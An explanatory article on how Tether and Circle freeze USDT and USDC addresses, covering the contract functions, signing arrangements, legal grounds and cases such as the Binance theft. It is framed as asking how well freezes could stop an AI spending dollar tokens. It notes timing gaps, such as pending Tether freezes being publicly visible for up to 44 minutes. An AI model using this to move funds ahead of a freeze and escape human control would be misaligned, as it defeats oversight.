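# How Tether and Circle freeze dollar tokens, and what that means for an AI that holds them

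## Dollar tokens and the companies that can stop them

A dollar token, or stablecoin, is a crypto token that a company issues and promises to redeem for one US dollar. Tether issues the largest, USDT, and Circle issues the second largest, USDC. People use these tokens to save in dollars, trade other crypto assets and pay each other across borders, often without a bank. After selling its tokens, each company can still freeze them at any address by adding that address to a list in the program that runs the token. The tokens then cannot leave that address. The industry also calls this blacklisting.

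Police, courts and theft victims turn to Tether and Circle when they want to stop money from moving in dollar tokens. A freeze is also one way an outsider might stop an AI from spending dollar tokens, which software can hold without a bank account or legal name. How well that would work depends on how the tokens move and who can block them, which a small payment can illustrate.

### One payment, from purchase to redemption

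Fortune reports that millions of people in Argentina and Nigeria have bought USDT to protect their savings from inflation. Suppose a translator in Argentina wants 1,000 USDT. She will probably not buy them from Tether, which deals directly with customers whose identity it has verified, many of them companies. Tether's *Wallet Service and Platform Update* (2017) directed everyone else to exchanges, online marketplaces where people trade crypto assets for each other and for ordinary money, and most small buyers still go there. She opens an account at one, shows her identity card and pays about 1,000 dollars. The exchange keeps the tokens at addresses it controls and records in its books that it owes her 1,000, much as a bank would, so she does not yet hold any tokens herself.

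She then moves the tokens into self-custody. Her wallet, an app on her phone, generates a private key, a very long secret number, and uses it to compute an address, a string of letters and digits she can show anyone. Nobody has to approve the address, and it has no name attached. Anyone who knows the key controls the tokens held there. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *CeFi vs. DeFi*, a comparison of conventional and blockchain finance, that users who have this control also bear most of the technical risk. If the translator loses her key, nobody can reset it for her.

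The tokens are recorded on a blockchain, not in the phone. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of, and they add to it one block of transactions at a time. Some blockchains, including Ethereum, also run programs. USDT on Ethereum is one of these programs, called a token contract, and it keeps a table of addresses and their balances. Tether runs a separate contract on each blockchain where it offers the token. When the exchange sends the translator her tokens, the contract lowers the exchange's balance by 1,000 and writes 1,000 next to her address.

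She pays a designer 200 USDT. Her wallet writes an instruction to move the tokens to the address the designer gave her, signs it with the private key and sends it to the network, along with a small fee in ether, Ethereum's native coin. The computers that assemble blocks pick up the instruction, and the network runs the contract. The contract checks that her balance covers the amount and that her address is not on Tether's list. If so, it subtracts 200 from her balance and adds 200 to the designer's. This can take seconds. No Tether employee looks at the payment, and the contract checks the list automatically every time.

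The designer can spend the tokens again or sell them on an exchange. Eventually a verified customer, often a trading firm, may return some of them to Tether for dollars, and Tether then takes those tokens out of circulation. This process, called redemption, keeps the price near one dollar even for people who never redeem their tokens. According to Qin and colleagues, traders buy the token when its price falls below a dollar because they can redeem it for a full dollar, and the issuer creates more tokens when the price rises above a dollar.

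The issuer keeps a reserve to honour the promise. NewsBTC's *Tether Reports $1.5B Q3 Profit as Excess USDT Reserves Near $8B* (2026) gives Tether's assets on 30 September 2026 as about $191.5 billion, against liabilities of $183.5 billion. About $132.4 billion of those assets was US Treasury debt, and another $27 billion or so was gold and bitcoin, according to the Taiwanese outlet 蕃新聞's *Tether第三季淨營業利潤15億美元 超額儲備近倍增至79.5億美元* (2026). The accounting firm BDO attested to these figures for that day only. Tether announced its first full audit, by KPMG, only in August 2026, according to Kharif's *Crypto firm Tether says KPMG completes long-promised audit* (2026). The company still does not answer questions about its ownership, according to Woodman's *Tether* (2026), an article for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

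The interest on the reserve goes to the issuer. Circle earned $658 million in reserve interest in the third quarter of 2026, out of revenue of $865 million (蕃新聞, *Circle第三季營收8.65億美元年增17% ARC代幣預售撐腰、裁員約5%*, 2026). Both companies therefore earn more when more people hold their tokens.

### The size of the two tokens

On 12 November 2026, there were $175.65 billion of USDT and $69.89 billion of USDC in a dollar-token market of $289.07 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar Stablecoin Supply Falls $14.86 Billion Over 30 Days* (2026). USDT therefore made up about 61% of the market and USDC about 24%, or 85% together. Later that month, Weeks and Kharif's Bloomberg article *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (2026) put the two tokens' joint share at 86%.

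Circle estimates its share is higher, at about 27% at the end of September, when $73.9 billion of USDC was in circulation. That would make the total market about $274 billion, so Circle presumably leaves out some tokens that other counts include. The market has also been shrinking, with little effect on the two companies' dominance. The fall over the 30 days to 12 November was the steepest since May 2022, and by 27 November the total stood at $283.62 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62 Billion* (2026).

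The remaining 15% or so may also be open to freezing. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) recounts that after thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026, two smaller issuers, World Liberty Financial and Ripple, froze tokens, as did Tether and Circle. The power to freeze seems to be common among companies that issue dollar tokens.

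### Who could have stopped the payment

While the translator's tokens were still at the exchange, it held the keys and could have refused to send them. It could no longer stop her once the tokens reached her own address. But the exchange checked her identity and knows which address she withdrew to, and Qin and colleagues note that exchanges can give such information to law enforcement. The blockchain is public, so anyone who has linked her name to the address can follow the 200 USDT to the designer.

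Some wallet companies keep their customers' keys and can block a payment just as an exchange can. The translator's wallet is only software, and its maker doesn't have the key. The maker could switch off the app, but the key would still work in another app.

The operators who assemble blocks can leave a transaction out. Qin and colleagues class this as temporary censorship, because another operator can still include the transaction in a block. Some parts of the crypto system also have committees with emergency powers. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* describes how the board of the Gnosis Bridge, which carries tokens between blockchains, temporarily halted outflows of several tokens, including USDC, during an attack on the trading protocol Balancer in November 2025. Such a committee could have held up the translator's tokens if she had been moving them across its bridge, but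 her payment stayed on one blockchain.

Tether could still have stopped the payment by adding her address to the list. The contract would then have rejected the payment, whichever app she used and whoever built the block. Qin and colleagues classify financial services by whether users hold their own assets, whether anyone can block a single transaction and whether anyone can block the whole system. By these tests, holders of USDT and USDC keep their own tokens, and outside parties cannot censor a transfer, but the issuer can. The paper concludes that these tokens, though commonly regarded as decentralised, are under central control.

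Each freeze applies to one issuer's token at one address. If the translator also keeps USDC, bitcoin or ether in the same wallet, a freeze by Tether does not affect them. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer who could freeze them. There was a partial exception after the Binance theft, when the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, used its emergency powers to freeze 8,425 ether on that network, worth about $19 million. An address can also belong to a program that pools many people's tokens, and a freeze there would block everyone in the pool, including those who had done nothing wrong.

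Both tokens are also open by default. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, distinguishes two kinds of control in its *Targeted report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets*. Deny-listing blocks certain addresses, while allow-listing restricts a token to addresses approved beforehand. USDT and USDC use deny-lists, so a new address can send and receive tokens immediately, and can keep doing so until the issuer has a reason to act and knows which address to block.

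### Freezes and the acts people confuse with them

News reports use "freeze", "seize" and "block" loosely. Weeks and Kharif, for instance, write of Tether "seizing" tokens when the company has only blacklisted an address. The differences matter to the holder, as the translator's case shows below.

| Act | Who carries it out | What it does to her 1,000 USDT |
|---|---|---|
| Account lock | An exchange, or a wallet company that has the key | She cannot withdraw tokens that the company holds for her. Tokens at her own address still move. |
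| Refusal to redeem | The issuer | She can still send the tokens or sell them to someone willing, but the issuer will not pay dollars for them. |
| Freeze | The issuer | The tokens stay at her address and she can do nothing with them. |
| Seizure | A court or agency, with the help of whoever can move the tokens | The state takes control of the tokens, and may later take ownership. |
| Burn | The issuer | The tokens cease to exist. The issuer may create the same amount at another address. |

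A freeze also prevents redemption, because redeeming tokens means sending them back to the issuer. *StableAML* (2026), a paper on detecting money laundering, defines a freeze as preventing an address from transferring, redeeming or otherwise moving its tokens. An issuer can also refuse to redeem tokens that holders can still transfer.

A court cannot edit a blockchain, so to seize tokens the authorities need the private key, the cooperation of an exchange that has it, or an issuer willing to burn the tokens and reissue them at an address the authorities control. According to CryptoSlate's *The US said no to CBDCs*, the GENIUS Act, the US federal statute on stablecoins, separates the acts that a lawful order can require of an issuer, which are to seize, freeze or burn tokens or to prevent their transfer. Holders have most reason to fear a burn. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, by the law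 firm EMM Legal, explains that burned tokens, unlike a frozen bank account, cannot be unfrozen, so the former holder can only claim compensation.

Tether's first freeze involved nearly all of these acts in turn. On 19 November 2017 an attacker took 30,950,010 USDT from Tether's treasury. The next day Tether (2017) announced that it would not redeem the stolen tokens, but this alone did not stop them from being moved. It asked exchanges and wallet companies to install new software that would reject transfers from the attacker's address. At the time, USDT ran on Omni, a system built on top of Bitcoin. The foundation behind Omni then added a feature that let Tether freeze the tokens in the protocol itself, without relying on each exchange to cooperate. Tether also planned to reclaim the tokens for its treasury, which required another software change.

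The first USDC freeze was much smaller. On 16 June 2020 Centre, which then issued the token, blacklisted an address holding 100,000 USDC at the request of law enforcement, according to The Block's *CENTRE appears to have blacklisted an address holding USDC* (2020). The token contract already included a blacklist function, so Centre could freeze the address with one transaction.

An issuer can freeze only what its contract's code allows it to freeze. It also needs grounds that it accepts, such as a court order or a breach of its own terms. Usually someone outside the company, such as the police or a robbed exchange, has to identify the address and request the freeze. The tokens can be moved before the issuer enters the freeze in the contract. Any tokens still at the address then stay there until the issuer releases or burns them. The steps would be the same if the holder were an AI system.

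## What a freeze does in the token's code

When the translator paid the designer, the USDT contract checked whether the translator's address was on Tether's list of frozen addresses. Anyone can read the code for that check, and Circle's code for USDC, to see what a freeze does. A frozen address can still receive USDT but not USDC. Tether can also erase a frozen balance, while Circle's current code has no function for doing so.

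### How Tether freezes USDT

On Ethereum, Tether's list is a second table next to the table of balances. It has one value for each address, true or false, and every address starts at false. In the source code, which the developer platform Alchemy publishes, three functions (commands that a transaction can call) deal with frozen addresses:

- `addBlackList` changes an address's value to true. This is the freeze.
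- `removeBlackList` changes it back to false.
- `destroyBlackFunds` sets the balance of a frozen address to zero and lowers the total supply of USDT by the same amount.

Only the contract's owner, an address that Tether controls, can call these functions. Each call leaves a public record on the blockchain.

`addBlackList` takes only an address, so Tether cannot freeze just 300 of the 1,000 USDT at an address, and the entry includes no end date or reason. The freeze covers all the USDT there, and any that arrives later, until Tether removes the entry. The address to be frozen is named `_evilUser` in the code, as *USDT Blacklist 2026* (2026), a guide by the blockchain security company BlockSec, points out, so the programmers seem to have had criminals in mind.

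The list blocks transfers only if the transfer functions check it separately, and OpenZeppelin, a security firm that audited the contract, criticised the design for this reason. Suppose Tether has frozen the translator's address and she tries to send 200 USDT. The contract checks that Tether has not paused the whole token, then looks up her address in the list, finds the value true and rejects the transfer. Her USDT balance does not change, but she still pays the network fee.

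She may also have given an app, such as a subscription service, permission to collect tokens from her. The freeze blocks these payments too, because the function that makes them, `transferFrom`, checks whether the address the tokens would leave is frozen.

Neither function checks the receiving address, so a payment to a frozen address goes through and the payer's wallet shows an ordinary confirmation. Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026), a study of every USDT freeze on the Ethereum and Tron blockchains up to 12 August 2026, counted $918 million paid into addresses after Tether froze them. The money went to 2,912 addresses, nearly three in ten of those studied. The code and these payments contradict BlockSec's *$1.26 Billion Frozen*, which says that a frozen address cannot receive USDT.

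Tether can destroy a balance only after freezing the address, because `destroyBlackFunds` fails for any address that is not on the blacklist. The function always erases the whole balance, and no function reverses it. The contract also has no function that moves frozen tokens to a victim. BlockSec's *Tether destroyBlackFunds* (2026) explains that to give a victim replacement tokens, Tether must first call `issue`, which creates them at the contract owner's address, and then send them in a separate transfer. Tether needs no signature from the frozen holder for any of these steps.

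The owner can also pause every USDT transfer on Ethereum or redirect transfers to a replacement contract. Redirecting transfers would not by itself unfreeze any address, because the old contract checks the list of frozen addresses before passing a transfer on.

### How Circle freezes USDC

Circle's contract divides control among several roles, each held by a particular address. According to Circle's design document, the blacklister freezes and unfreezes addresses, the pauser can halt the whole token, and minters create and burn tokens. The owner can give these roles to other addresses, and the admin can replace the contract's code. Circle controls all of the roles, so the division limits the damage from a stolen key more than it limits Circle. A thief with only the blacklister's key could freeze people's USDC but could not create any.

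The USDC contract checks whether either the sender or the recipient is frozen. If Circle freezes the designer's address and the translator sends USDC there, the transfer fails and the translator keeps her tokens. If Tether had frozen the address and she had sent USDT, the transfer would have gone through and the tokens would have been stuck there.

Circle records a freeze in the same number as the balance. Circle's *FiatTokenV2_2.sol* (2023), the source code of the current version, stores one number of 256 binary digits, or bits, for each address. The lower 255 bits hold the balance and the highest bit shows whether the address is frozen. USDC counts in millionths of a dollar, so 100 USDC is stored as 100,000,000. A freeze sets the highest bit to 1, which makes the stored number

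2²⁵⁵ + 100,000,000.

The contract ignores the highest bit when it displays the balance, so the holder's wallet still shows 100 USDC. Removing the freeze sets the bit back to 0. Circle adopted this layout to make the check cheaper, and its *Announcing: USDC v2.2* (2023) estimated that the change would cut the network fee for an ordinary transfer by about 7%.

The layout also protects a frozen balance from change. Before writing a new balance, the contract checks the highest bit, and if it is 1, the whole transaction fails. The same version let frozen addresses give others permission to collect their tokens, which earlier versions had blocked. Circle reasoned that such permission moves no money, and collecting the tokens would still fail.

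### Whether Circle can destroy frozen USDC

USDC currently has no function that destroys a frozen balance. Only minters can use its `burn` function, they can burn only their own tokens, and the function fails if the minter's address is frozen. Another role, the rescuer, can recover tokens sent to the contract's own address by mistake, but not tokens at other addresses. Before accepting USDC on the X Layer blockchain, the lending service Aave (2026) reviewed the contract and published a list of its sensitive functions, none of which erases another holder's balance. In September 2026, Aave found that the code on X Layer matched Circle's production code.

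BlockSec's guide to the USDT blacklist attributes an equivalent burn function to Circle, but the source code and Circle's position in a 2026 Wisconsin case both contradict this. Circle argued that it could not invalidate frozen USDC and reissue it to the authorities, according to *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*, an article by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

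Circle could give itself that ability, because USDC is upgradeable. The public USDC address is a proxy contract that keeps the balances but forwards every instruction to a second contract, which contains the rules. The proxy's admin can point it to a contract with new rules without changing the balances or the public address. Circle introduced the current version this way, on a schedule that ran from November 2023 to January 2024, and told users they did not need to do anything.

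Joshua Cooper-Duckett, who traces crypto for the firm Cryptoforensic Investigators, told ICIJ that Circle could simply update the code to allow burning. Circle did not answer ICIJ's question about this. Circle's statement to the court was accurate about the present code, but Circle can change that code. Changing it for one case would be a large step, since it would put every USDC holder on that blockchain under new rules. Aave's review calls the power to replace the code the highest-impact power in the whole system.

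### Who has to sign

The USDT contract requires approval from only one address, the owner. That address is a multisig, a program that acts only when enough of its key holders approve. QRIndex, a small site that covers risks in crypto systems, reports that three out of six must approve on Ethereum and two on Tron. Bitquery's description of a single key that controls both freezing and destruction therefore fits the USDT contract but not the multisig that owns it.

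A Tether freeze has two stages. On Tron, as BlockSec describes it, one key holder submits the freeze, which is immediately visible on the blockchain, and a second confirms it. The address can send USDT as usual until the confirmation adds it to the blacklist, and BlockSec reports gaps of up to 44 minutes between the two steps. Requiring more than one approval makes it harder for one employee or a thief with one stolen key to freeze somebody's money, but it also gives public notice of a freeze before it takes effect.

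Circle's arrangement gives no advance notice of a freeze. Aave's review reports that separate wallets hold the USDC roles and that each wallet uses multi-party computation, in which several parties each hold part of a key and together produce one signature. The parties coordinate off the blockchain, so it shows only the finished freeze. The contract also has no timelock, which would impose a wait between an instruction and its effect.

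Anyone can count the approvals in Tether's multisig, but outsiders cannot confirm how many people it takes to replace USDC's code. Tesseract Academy's *USDC Has a Different Upgrade Key on Every Chain* (2026), a study of who can alter token contracts, looked up the address with that power on six blockchains, including Ethereum. It found a different address on each, and each looked like an ordinary account with one key. The study concludes that Circle almost certainly guards these keys carefully, but notes that a key split among nine people looks the same on the blockchain as one kept on a laptop.

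### How the controls differ on Tron and Solana

An issuer has to freeze an address separately on each blockchain. Tether's contracts on Tron and Ethereum have the same three functions, and both let frozen addresses receive tokens, but each keeps its own list. BlockSec explains that a freeze on Tron therefore does not affect tokens on Ethereum. If the translator has USDT on both blockchains, Tether would have to make another entry on Ethereum, with another round of approvals, to freeze her tokens there too.

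On Solana, issuers usually use a program that many tokens share instead of writing their own token contract. Each issuer names one authority that can create its token and another that can freeze it. Tesseract Academy found that each USDC authority is a multisig that requires signatures from two of four key holders, and that the two groups have no signers in common. Anyone can check this on the blockchain.

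That separation is stronger than the one on Ethereum, where USDC's admin could install new code that gives any address the power to freeze, create or destroy tokens, whatever roles exist today. BlockSec cautions that USDT's controls vary on blockchains other than Ethereum and Tron, so the functions described above may not exist on all of them.

### One address with three assets

Suppose someone has the private key to an Ethereum address that holds 100 USDT, 100 USDC and 1 ether. The table shows what they can still do after each issuer freezes the address.

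| Action | After Tether freezes | After Circle freezes | After both freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the 100 USDT | No | Yes | No |
| Receive more USDT | Yes, but it is then stuck | Yes | Yes, but it is then stuck |
| Send the 100 USDC | Yes | No | No |
| Receive more USDC | Yes | No | No |
| Send the ether or pay fees with it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

After both freezes, the holder can still sign transactions with the private key and the network will still process them, but any attempt to send USDC or USDT will fail. The holder can also still spend the ether. If the holder tries to buy USDC with it, the whole trade fails because the seller's program cannot deliver the tokens. A purchase of USDT would succeed, but the holder could not send the new tokens either.

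Tether could then destroy the 100 USDT, leaving the wallet with a USDT balance of zero. The 100 USDC would stay visible as long as Circle kept the freeze in place and did not change the token's code.

### When many people share the frozen address

If 400 people deposit a total of 500,000 USDC and an equal value of ether in a trading pool, so that others can exchange one for the other, the USDC contract has a single entry for their USDC, the pool's address with a balance of 500,000. The pool's own program tracks each person's share, but the USDC contract does not use those records. Circle can therefore freeze the whole pool, but not one depositor's share of it.

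If Circle freezes the pool, trading stops, because every trade moves USDC in or out. Depositors may also lose access to their ether. Pools commonly pay out some of each asset when a depositor withdraws, and Qin and colleagues explain that a blockchain transaction can bundle several steps so that they all succeed or all fail. When the USDC transfer fails, the ether stays in the pool too.

A Tether freeze would affect a pool of USDT and ether differently, because the pool could still receive USDT but could not send it. Traders could still buy ether from the pool, but they could not sell ether to it for USDT. They would buy some whenever the market price of ether rose, and the pool could not buy any back when the price fell. Depositors would gradually be left with less ether and more USDT that they could not withdraw.

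Bridges have a similar weakness. A typical bridge locks tokens at an address on one blockchain and creates substitutes on another. If the token's issuer freezes that address, the substitutes still circulate, but nobody can exchange them for the original tokens, and their price is likely to fall. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* reports that Circle froze at least one bridge contract, among 16 business addresses it blocked because of a civil lawsuit. In May 2026, Circle froze a contract that issued a confidential version of USDC, and its holders could no longer redeem it, according to BeInCrypto's *Circle Freezes $12.6 Million in Confidential USDC, Exposing Surveillance Risks*.

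Lending services protect lenders by selling a borrower's collateral when it loses too much value. Aave's review warns that a freeze or a pause can interrupt those sales. If prices keep falling in the meantime, lenders may not get all their money back.

### Compared with other emergency powers

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) classifies emergency powers over blockchains and tokens by how much they affect and who can use them. They can affect anything from a single account to a whole network. The decision can belong to a fixed set of key holders, an appointed body or a wider vote. The table compares the issuers' powers with some of the paper's examples.

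| Power | What it affects | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Address freeze by Tether or Circle | One token at one address | The issuer's key holders |
| Pause of USDT or USDC | All transfers of that token on one blockchain | The issuer's key holders |
| Halt of BNB Chain after a $570 million theft, 2022 | A whole blockchain | Key holders |
| Emergency pause by Aave's guardians | A lending service | An appointed group |
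| Recovery of stolen funds on the Sui blockchain, 2025 | The addresses holding the funds | A vote, with 90.9% of the stake |
| Change to Ethereum after the theft from The DAO, an investment fund, 2016 | A whole blockchain | The wider community |

Elem and Talmon list issuer freezes under both single accounts and whole assets. Both classifications are partly right, because each freeze applies to one address but the issuer can freeze any holder of the token. Freezing a large pool can also do as much damage as shutting down the pool's program.

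The Sui vote also shows that a blockchain's own rules can sometimes be used against particular addresses without a token issuer. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains that found working functions for freezing funds on 16 of them, and another 19 that could add such functions with fairly small changes. Tether and Circle can't freeze the ether in the three-asset example, but someone else might be able to freeze a native coin on another blockchain.

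According to the paper, powers held by few people should work faster but attract more suspicion of arbitrary use. In its data on 705 thefts and other exploits, how long it took to contain the damage varied with who held the power. Narrow measures, aimed at accounts or single features, succeeded at least as often as broad ones and were slightly faster in the typical case. That is mildly encouraging for address freezes, although the data mix many kinds of intervention and do not test Tether's and Circle's freezes separately.

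Neither token contract holds its issuer to a limited mandate or a duty to report afterwards, though appointed bodies often have both. A freeze needs only a valid signature, and any further limits have to come from the law or the issuer's own terms.

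## The grounds on which Tether and Circle will freeze

Tether's and Circle's written rules, their public statements and the law give four main grounds for a freeze: a sanctions listing, a court order, a request from police or another agency, and the issuer's own judgement. The law can force an issuer to act on a listing or an order, but the issuer can choose whether to act on an ordinary police request or its own suspicion.

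| Ground | Tether | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions listing | Has frozen listed addresses as a standing policy since December 2023 | Must freeze, as a US company |
| Court order | Must obey courts with authority over it | Must obey courts with authority over it, but may object first |
| Request from police or another agency | May freeze, and often does so without a court order | Said in April 2026 that it acts only under legal compulsion, but froze after requests in October 2026 |
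| Own judgement | May freeze where it considers this prudent | Policy allows it only to protect the token; terms also allow it for suspected illegal activity |

### Sanctions listings

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, publishes a list of people and organisations whose property Americans must block. Some entries include blockchain addresses. An issuer can freeze those addresses in its token contract without further evidence. But a listed person can create a new address in seconds, and the issuer can freeze it only after somebody has linked it to that person.

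Circle has to obey because it is a US company. Its Stablecoin Access Denial Policy, a short document on when it will freeze, commits it to blocking addresses to "comply with a law, regulation, or legal order". The *USDC Terms*, which Circle says bind anyone who holds the token, exclude people on the list, anyone whom a listed person owns or controls, and anyone in a territory under general sanctions. The terms name Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria as such territories. If the translator in Argentina held USDC, she would be promising under these terms that she was not an excluded person and was not holding the tokens for one, even though she had never dealt with Circle.

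Circle also provides wallets that developers can build into their own products. It screens payments on that platform for addresses on the OFAC list and takes action against the wallets involved. It accepts no general duty to do this outside the platform, and its terms disclaim any obligation to trace where a holder's USDC came from.

Tether considers itself outside US jurisdiction, and for years it froze addresses under US sanctions only if they belonged to its customers or if US authorities asked. The difference between its policy and Circle's became public in August 2022.

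### The Tornado Cash sanctions

That month OFAC put Tornado Cash on its list, accusing it of helping criminals launder money. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a set of programs on Ethereum that pool many people's deposits so that outsiders cannot easily match a withdrawal to the deposit behind it. The listed addresses included those of the programs, which anyone could use.

Circle froze more than 75,000 USDC belonging to users with ties to the mixer, according to *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*, a page by a criminal defence firm in Tampa. Tether froze nothing. In a statement about two weeks after the listing, Tether gave several reasons:

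- No US agency had asked it to freeze the addresses, although it was in almost daily contact with US law enforcement.
- OFAC had not told issuers to freeze listed addresses that belonged to people other than their own customers.
- Police sometimes told Tether to leave a suspicious address alone, because a freeze would alert the suspects and might make them abandon the money.
- Tether was not a US person and did not accept US customers.

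The statement said that freezing such addresses unilaterally could be "highly disruptive and reckless". It also called Circle's action premature if US authorities had not requested it, and noted that Paxos, a dollar-token issuer regulated in New York, had not frozen the addresses either.

Tether's point about alerting suspects was weak here because OFAC had already published the addresses, though it would make sense in a secret investigation. The example of Paxos is stronger, since it suggests that even regulated US companies disagreed about what the listing required. Circle still had more reason than Tether to be cautious, because a US company that fails to block sanctioned property can face penalties.

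Circle had followed the government's listing, as its policy required. In November 2024 a US federal appeals court held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that OFAC had exceeded its authority by sanctioning the mixer's unchangeable programs, because nobody owned them and they were therefore not property. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list in March 2025.

By then Tether had adopted Circle's position. In December 2023 it announced that it would freeze listed addresses even if they did not belong to its customers. Blockworks' *16 months later, Tether finally bends to OFAC* reports that Tether then froze 161 wallets, including some linked to Tornado Cash. Tether said it aimed to prevent misuse of its tokens "proactively", though the year before it had criticised acting without a specific request. Tether chose this policy itself, so it could presumably change it again, whereas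 Circle would need a change in the law or the list.

### Court orders

A court order gives an issuer a document to check, a judge who has taken responsibility for it and, usually, a way to appeal. Under its policy, Circle accepts orders from US courts, US authorities and other government bodies with jurisdiction over the company. A later version of the policy refers to US and French authorities, according to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny*. This is probably because Circle issues USDC in the European Union through a French company.

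The order can also come from a state court. In August 2025 a county court in Wisconsin ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 stolen USDC, and ICIJ reports that Circle did so immediately. Circle objected only to a later warrant to replace those tokens with new ones for the sheriff. Besides its technical argument, it said the court lacked jurisdiction.

Circle also reserves the right to object to an order that covers a platform's pooled funds if it decides that the freeze would threaten its own token. The policy does not mention harm to the platform's customers as a separate reason to object, and it does not require Circle to object at all. In March 2026 the company froze 16 business addresses under a sealed civil order, and AMLBot reports that the businesses had no advance notice.

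Under the policy, Circle may lift a freeze once the authority that ordered it formally confirms that the order no longer applies, so a holder who convinces Circle that a court-ordered freeze was a mistake may still have to convince the court. The policy sets no deadline for this. Circle also commits to regularly publishing the list of frozen addresses, the amount of frozen tokens and the matching reserves, which is more than the token contract requires.

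Tether's terms are less detailed. They allow Tether to freeze tokens where applicable law requires it, according to *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026), a whitepaper for businesses that use dollar tokens. It is harder to determine which law applies to Tether than to Circle, because Tether is headquartered in El Salvador. A court elsewhere may not be able to compel it directly. But Tether keeps most of its reserve in US government debt, so it has a strong practical reason not to defy US courts.

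Courts can also order companies to keep an existing freeze in place. After the Binance theft, a court in Abu Dhabi ordered Circle, World Liberty Financial and 16 other firms to keep the stolen tokens frozen, according to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026). The issuers had already frozen the tokens, and the order prevented them from unfreezing them before a further hearing on 1 December.

### Requests from police and other agencies

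A detective who has traced stolen tokens to an address can ask the issuer to freeze it. The issuer can refuse unless the request has legal force.

Tether often agrees to law enforcement requests to freeze tokens. In a 2022 statement, it said it would comply when a "verified law enforcement agent" made a legitimate request, and that US agencies always provided precise details. It did not ask for a court order, and ICIJ confirms that Tether grants some requests without one. Tether also said in the statement that it would not freeze the wallets of exchanges and other services.

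BlockSec finds that law enforcement requests are the most common trigger for a USDT freeze, but that Tether publishes no step-by-step policy. A holder cannot look up how much evidence police must supply or which countries' police requests Tether will accept. Tether says its freezes follow "appropriate legal proceedings and risk assessments", but it defines neither.

In a New York lawsuit, a company called Riverstone alleges that Tether froze eight of its wallets, holding $45 million, in April 2025 after an informal request from a Bulgarian police department. According to *How To Freeze Stablecoin?*, Riverstone also alleges that Tether gave it no legal document to justify the freeze and referred it to the Bulgarian authorities, who did not reply. These are one side's claims, but if they are accurate, Tether froze the money at the request of a police force that was far from both companies and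 had not shown its evidence to a judge.

Circle's public position in early 2026 was much stricter. Thieves had taken more than $270 million from the trading protocol Drift, and critics had attacked Circle for not freezing stolen USDC. On 10 April, Circle defended its approach in *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026). It describes freezing as a compliance obligation and says it uses the power "only when we are legally compelled by an appropriate authority, through lawful process". Circle argues that this limit protects holders from arbitrary or political interference.

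Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, took the same position at a press conference in Seoul that month, but news reports differ on whether he insisted on a court order. BlockPort's *Circle will not freeze USDC without court order* reports that he did. Gizmodo, relying on a report by CoinDesk, says he would accept either a court order or "direction from law enforcement". The difference matters because some agencies can issue binding orders without going to a judge. Gizmodo's version fits Circle's written policy better, since under that policy Circle accepts legal orders from authorities as well as courts. Neither the policy nor the April post commits Circle to acting on an informal request.

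### The issuers' own judgement

*Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* reports that Tether's terms also allow a freeze whenever Tether "deems it prudent". This wording doesn't require a crime, an outside request or any particular evidence. It could cover both the 2017 freeze, after thieves had robbed Tether itself, and a freeze based on mere suspicion.

Circle's policy is narrower. Without a legal obligation, Circle will consider blocking an address only if failing to do so would threaten the "security, integrity, or reliability" of its token network. The policy's example is a thief who steals one of Circle's keys and creates unauthorised USDC. An ordinary theft from a customer or an exchange looks different, because the stolen tokens are genuine and the dollars behind them are still in the reserve. But Circle has sole discretion to decide what counts as a threat.

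The *USDC Terms* allow Circle to block addresses that it determines, in its sole discretion, "may be associated with illegal activity" or with a breach of the terms. CryptoSlate compares the documents and concludes that the terms and Circle's agreement with account holders give the company considerably more latitude than the policy implies.

CryptoSlate's comparison leaves out a distinction in Circle's terms. They let Circle "block" any suspicious address, but "freeze" the associated USDC only if Circle itself holds the address for a customer. Blocking an address in the token contract stops all its USDC from moving anyway, so the distinction probably gives someone in self-custody little protection. The terms also let Circle freeze USDC that a holder sends to or receives from a blocked address.

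The policy and the terms can both be accurate, because a company may reserve a right in its contract and also announce that it does not intend to use it. But a holder who relies on the announcement is trusting Circle not to change its mind, and a victim who wants Circle to use the right has no clear way to make it do so.

### What Circle did differently in October 2026

Circle appeared to change its approach after the Binance theft. Weeks and Kharif write that Circle's philosophy "until recently" had been to act only after a court order. After requests from Binance and the US government, Circle froze about $1.1 billion of USDC and Tether froze more than $1.5 billion of USDT.

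Tether had made this kind of decision before, but this freeze was unusually large. Its chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, announced it as a response to a "potential" hack, before Binance had published a detailed account of what happened (Chowdhary, 2026, *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack*).

Circle's decision is harder to reconcile with its earlier statements, because the reported court action came after the freeze. EconoTimes' *U.S. Court Authorizes Seizure or Restraint of More Than $1.2 Billion* (2026) is dated 14 November, about two weeks after the theft. On 23 November the US government asked a court for permanent ownership of more than $1.1 billion of the stolen assets, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Thompson's *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack*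 (2026) reports that a court order covered the frozen USDC by then. Circle has stressed that its freeze did not decide who owned the tokens.

Circle's action has at least three possible explanations. It may have treated the US government's request as a binding direction, in which case it followed its existing policy and the only mistake was describing that policy as requiring a court order. It may have decided that a theft of more than $6 billion threatened the USDC network, which would apply the policy's exception for such threats well beyond the example the policy gives. Or it may have become willing to freeze on a credible request, with the court order to come later.

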